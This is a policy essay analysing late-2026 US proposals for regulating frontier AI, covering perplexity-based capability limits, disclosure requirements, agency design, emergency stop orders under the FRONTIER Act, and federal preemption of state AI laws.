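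Limiting what models can do would avoid having to estimate how often they will cause harm. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

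To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N).

If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be √(2 × 8) = 4, the same as if it guessed among four equally likely tokens every time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

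This number is attractive to a legislature because testers can measure it cheaply, and people who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can still agree on a model's score. But the score depends on the test passage and how the model divides words into tokens, so a law would have to specify both.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. If two models both have a perplexity of 4 but one has had much more of this training, that one may be far better at carrying out a long cyberattack, yet both would count the same under the limit.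 A company close to the limit would therefore have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't count.

Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement among companies, with limits that would change over time. If Congress wrote a fixed perplexity limit into law, it would have to amend the figure whenever the link between prediction and danger changed. If it let a regulator update the figure, the regulator would be choosing how capable a model may be. Even with a fixed figure, someone would have to decide which safeguards were "adequate" for a model that crossed it.

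### Disclosure instead of a required outcome

Legislators can avoid setting an acceptable level of risk by requiring companies to publish how they handle risk. A regulator that enforces such a law only has to check whether a company has published the right documents, told the truth in them and kept its promises. The FRONTIER Act combines publication requirements with its benefit test. A developer would have to publish its risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Each year an outside auditor would report whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety framework.

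The developer, rather than the regulator or the legislature, chooses the level of risk under this device, though anyone who reads the documents can put pressure on it. That pressure works best when the readers are the people at risk. Parents who learn that a chatbot encourages self-harm can stop their children using it. If a business learns that the model behind its coding assistant slightly raises everyone's chance of dying in an epidemic, it has much less reason to switch.

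Public reports may also omit what readers need. The FRONTIER Act would let developers black out trade secrets and details of their safeguards, although the Under Secretary would receive full copies. Companies are also hard to compare. Reviewing OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that comparable transparency reports, severe-risk evaluations and outside audits all rely on methods that do not yet exist. A legislature that requires them still leaves someone to invent the methods. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, stresses that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter well beyond the state, so even a disclosure law leaves important decisions to officials.

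In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders. They argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that "the government, not AI companies" should set them. This would take the choice of acceptable risk away from developers, but "the government" could mean Congress or an agency, and that difference matters a great deal to critics of a safety mandate.

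### Ranked objectives and separate agencies

A legislature that wants a regulator to prevent both catastrophes and present-day harms can give it two objectives and rank them. Britain's bank supervisor, for example, must put the safety and soundness of banks first, and it promotes competition and economic growth only as far as it reasonably can while doing so.

If the legislature ranks the regulator's objectives, the regulator doesn't have to choose which one wins in a conflict. Ranking works well when an agency can tell that it has done enough for the first objective, as a central bank can when inflation is at its target. But a regulator that puts preventing catastrophes first can always run another test that lowers the risk a little. If it followed the ranking strictly, it would never work on its second objective, reducing the benefits lost through wrongful refusals. To avoid this, the legislature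 would have to specify the level of catastrophic risk at which the regulator may turn to the second objective.

Another difficulty is that rewarding workers for the tasks their employer can measure draws effort away from their other tasks. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

Suppose an AI regulator has 100 staff who either settle complaints about refused benefits or search new models for dangerous abilities. On each task, the first 50 people do 10 units of good each a year. Anyone beyond that does only 2, because the others have already taken the most useful work. With 50 people on each task, the agency does

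50 × 10 + 50 × 10 = 1,000 units.

Congress can count settled complaints but can't see how much good the searches do. If it ties the agency's budget to the count, the head of the agency gains by moving everyone to complaints, which produces

50 × 10 + 50 × 2 = 600 units.

The part Congress can measure has risen from 500 to 600, so the agency appears to have improved, but it now does 40% less good.

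In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer can remedy the problem by weakening the reward for the measurable task or by giving the tasks to different people. If Congress created one agency for searches and another for complaints, with 50 staff each, no regulator could move staff from searches to complaints. Congress would have decided how many people did searches, though it would still find it hard to tell how well they were doing.

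In this example the regulator neglects catastrophes. Critics of the Catastrophic Conception fear the reverse, which the same theory can also explain. If members of Congress give more attention to one dramatic break-in by AI agents than to thousands of refused claims, an agency that wants a larger budget will move staff from refused claims to break-ins.

Evidence from existing agencies broadly fits the theory. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber argued that agencies tend to neglect a secondary goal if it conflicts with their main one and is hard to measure. The US Forest Service, for example, had to manage forests for timber, recreation and wildlife, but for decades it favoured timber, which is easy to measure. Biber also warned that dividing goals between agencies does not remove the conflict, because somebody above them still has to settle it. This is less efficient,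 but it suits legislators who want to settle the conflict themselves.

Christopher Carrigan tested the idea more widely in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). Using the White House budget office's ratings of federal programmes, he found that agencies that combined regulation with other work performed worse on average than agencies that only regulated. The evidence is only suggestive, because agencies with mixed duties may also have harder jobs, and Carrigan did not conclude that regulation should always be separated from other work. The Minerals Management Service sold offshore drilling leases, collected the revenue and regulated safety, and the government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion killed 11 people in 2010. Many people blamed its conflicting duties, but Carrigan gave more weight to political and public demand for offshore drilling. A separate AI safety agency would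 face similar pressure if voters and politicians wanted powerful models quickly.

Several agencies can also share one objective. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the national standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI, much as officials already grade nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and federal examiners inside the companies would deal only with national security. If Congress adopted this plan, it would choose which harms to cover, but the agencies would still decide what level of danger is unacceptable. If the health agency wanted a stricter level than the defence agency, someone would have to settle the disagreement.

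### Scheduled votes and public panels

Legislators can also require themselves to revisit a question by using a sunset clause, which ends a regulator's power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The regulator may still make value choices until then, but it needs the legislature's consent to continue.

A power that expires unless the legislature renews it can end because nobody gets round to renewing it. In July 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 409–1 to extend a programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists. One senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed, although hardly any members had decided that the plants no longer needed protection. An AI regulator's powers could end the same way, and a company that expected this might delay complying.

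The FRONTIER Act provides for reports to Congress but does not schedule a vote. The Under Secretary would summarise safety incidents each year from 2028, and congressional auditors would report yearly on whether the private assessors (IVOs) were independent of the AI industry.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would leave much more to Congress. One of its stated purposes is to give Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs for federal oversight (U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)). The Department of Energy would test AI systems and send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from superintelligence, says in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the options include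 licensing, a new agency and even nationalisation. Elected politicians would choose among options supplied by experts. But the bill could not make Congress act on the plan, and AI could change a lot in the year before it arrives.

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 shows how to combine expert advice with a vote. A committee of experts recommends a limit on the country's emissions for a five-year period. The government then proposes a figure, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and must explain any departure from the advice. An AI law could have a panel recommend the highest acceptable yearly chance of a mass-casualty event, with the legislature voting on the figure every two years. Members would then have to commit publicly to a number, which they have so far avoided. But they would need much more trustworthy estimates than anyone has now, because the chance of an AI catastrophe,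 unlike a country's emissions, can only be guessed at.

The panel could consist of ordinary citizens, since how much risk is acceptable isn't a technical question. NICE, the body that advises which treatments England's health service should fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 people in 2002 to help it with value judgements. In 2006 most of the council's members wanted NICE to take account of the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in danger whatever the cost. NICE rejected the rule because the money would come from other patients. The council had made the value choice openly, but NICE remained free to make a different one. A legislature that wanted to prevent this could have the panel report to it directly. It could also test whether describing the same risk differently changed the panel's answer.

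### Emergency orders that expire

Legislators cannot vote on every dangerous model in time, so most recent federal proposals give officials some power to stop one quickly. Time limits and court review are meant to keep officials from using this power to decide more generally which models may exist.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed scheme. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting a model after a preliminary finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30 days. A provisional order could last at most 45 days. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written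 reasons. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could face up to 10 years in prison. The section would also be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would keep officials from using a vaguer law to bypass the harms and procedure Congress chose.

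The limits are weaker than they look. A developer could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, except to bring constitutional claims, so a model could be unavailable for up to 45 days because of a preliminary finding that no judge had reviewed. A judge could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but would not independently reassess the danger. The Secretary could also renew an order any number of times without a vote in Congress.

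Experience with the National Emergencies Act of 1976 suggests that officials renew such powers readily. Presidents have to renew a national emergency every year, and they have renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Under Britain's stricter Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Congress could similarly let the Secretary issue the first 90-day order alone but require a vote for any extension, though a deadlocked Congress might then let a dangerous model return to the market.

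The bill's definition of "imminent" is a more basic problem because it requires only that the risk be "present or impending", not that the disaster be near. A model with a steady 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of contributing to mass deaths presents that risk every day it is available. If 1 in 10,000 is "material", the Secretary could call the risk imminent. Congress could fix this by requiring evidence that the harm itself is likely within a stated period, such as 90 days.

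Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises a related problem with proposals from California and Congress, which assume that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. Without a defined trigger, an official still decides what counts as one, even if a time limit restricts how long that decision lasts.

### How the federal proposals divide the choices

Congress had several proposals before it by late 2026. Of those compared below, only the July FRONTIER Act has a full published text. On 19 November Lori Trahan, its main Democratic sponsor, released a summary of an updated version and promised the bill text later (Targeted News Service). Small changes of wording could alter most of the devices for keeping value choices with the legislature, so how the updated version divides those choices between Congress and the regulator will remain uncertain until its text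 appears.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. Under the outline, the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and allow civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

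Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the talks based on aides and others close to them. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

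| Proposal | Which harms | How much risk | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Congress lists them | Congress sets a benefit test. The Under Secretary, IVOs and developers fill it in | Secretary of Commerce, by orders of 45 and then 90 days. Courts review final orders | Displaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Dangers from frontier models, with the wording still to come | Federal safety requirements, with outside checks | "Targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger | Sets a minimum. States may go further |
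| Senate talks, as reported in September | Catastrophic risks. Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats | A duty of care, with the government judging which models are unsafe | Government may block a release. The company may sue | Overrides state AI laws |

The Senate plan would probably give officials and judges the most discretion over acceptable risk unless its text defined "unsafe". Requiring a company to design products with the goal of preventing disaster also doesn't limit the risk to a set level, since a company can sincerely pursue that goal and still release a dangerous model. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts who would verify and test their models. Who runs those tests has become one of the main disputes.

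A duty of care can cover harms other than catastrophes. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would require developers to prevent and reduce "foreseeable harm to users" (Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*). That phrase could cover users whom a chatbot encourages to kill themselves, but not the victims of a biological attack, who may never have used the model. A duty of care can therefore protect almost entirely different people depending on how the statute defines harm.

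In October 2026 Politico published Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

### Why preemption matters

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal law can set a floor, as the federal minimum wage does, and let states require more, or it can set a ceiling, which stops them from requiring more. If a federal regulator's objective is narrow and covers only catastrophes, states can still act on bias, fraud and harmful chatbots under a floor. If the law also stops states from acting on those harms, people may lose existing protection without any federal protection to replace it.

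People left out of a narrow mandate can normally ask state politicians to protect them in some other way, but if federal law preempts state law, Congress may be the only legislature that can do so.

The FRONTIER Act is drafted to limit which state laws it displaces. It would preserve general laws that do not target AI developers, laws protecting children from AI, and states' power to use consumer protection, civil rights or privacy law to regulate how businesses use AI. It would displace state rules in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace.

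The incident-reporting clause is wider than its purpose requires. It covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and isn't limited to catastrophes or frontier models. Suppose a state required chatbot companies to report every adult who died after a chatbot encouraged suicide. A company that built its own chatbot could argue that federal law displaced the rule because it made the company, as a developer, report a safety incident. The FRONTIER Act itself would not require a report, because separate deaths do not together count as a catastrophe. The exception for children would save a similar rule about teenagers, but this rule concerns adults. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes the broader criticism that drafting problems could extend the bill's preemption to state laws protecting patients and consumers.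 Congress could fix the clause by limiting it to incidents that bear on catastrophic risk.

Another gap, ARI points out, is that preemption would take effect at once, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, states would lose their powers that day, but large developers would not need a federal safety framework until January 2028. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, compulsory assessments could begin in about July 2028 at the earliest, a year after the first licence.

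Supporters of preemption have a reasonable case for uniform rules on catastrophes. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argue that the risks cross state lines. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, and fifty different audits of it might cost far more than one without making anyone safer. But this argument applies mainly to the harms that the federal law covers. If Congress has made no rule about adult suicides linked to chatbots, a state rule about them has no national standard to conflict with.

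States also experiment with rules that federal legislators may later copy. The FRONTIER Act, for example, uses much of California's definition of catastrophic risk. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for state baseline safety standards. Under a federal floor such as the SAFE AI Act's, the state could adopt those standards and check whether companies complied. On a plain reading, the July FRONTIER Act displaces only disclosure, audit and reporting rules, so California might still be able to set a safety standard, but it could not require the audits that would show whether developers met it.

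How long federal law displaces state law also matters. The June draft's preemption was broader in some respects than the FRONTIER Act's, but it would have ended after three years, whereas the FRONTIER Act's has no end date. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner). An end date would at least make Congress vote again to keep states out, after people had had some years to see which harms the federal regulator ignored.
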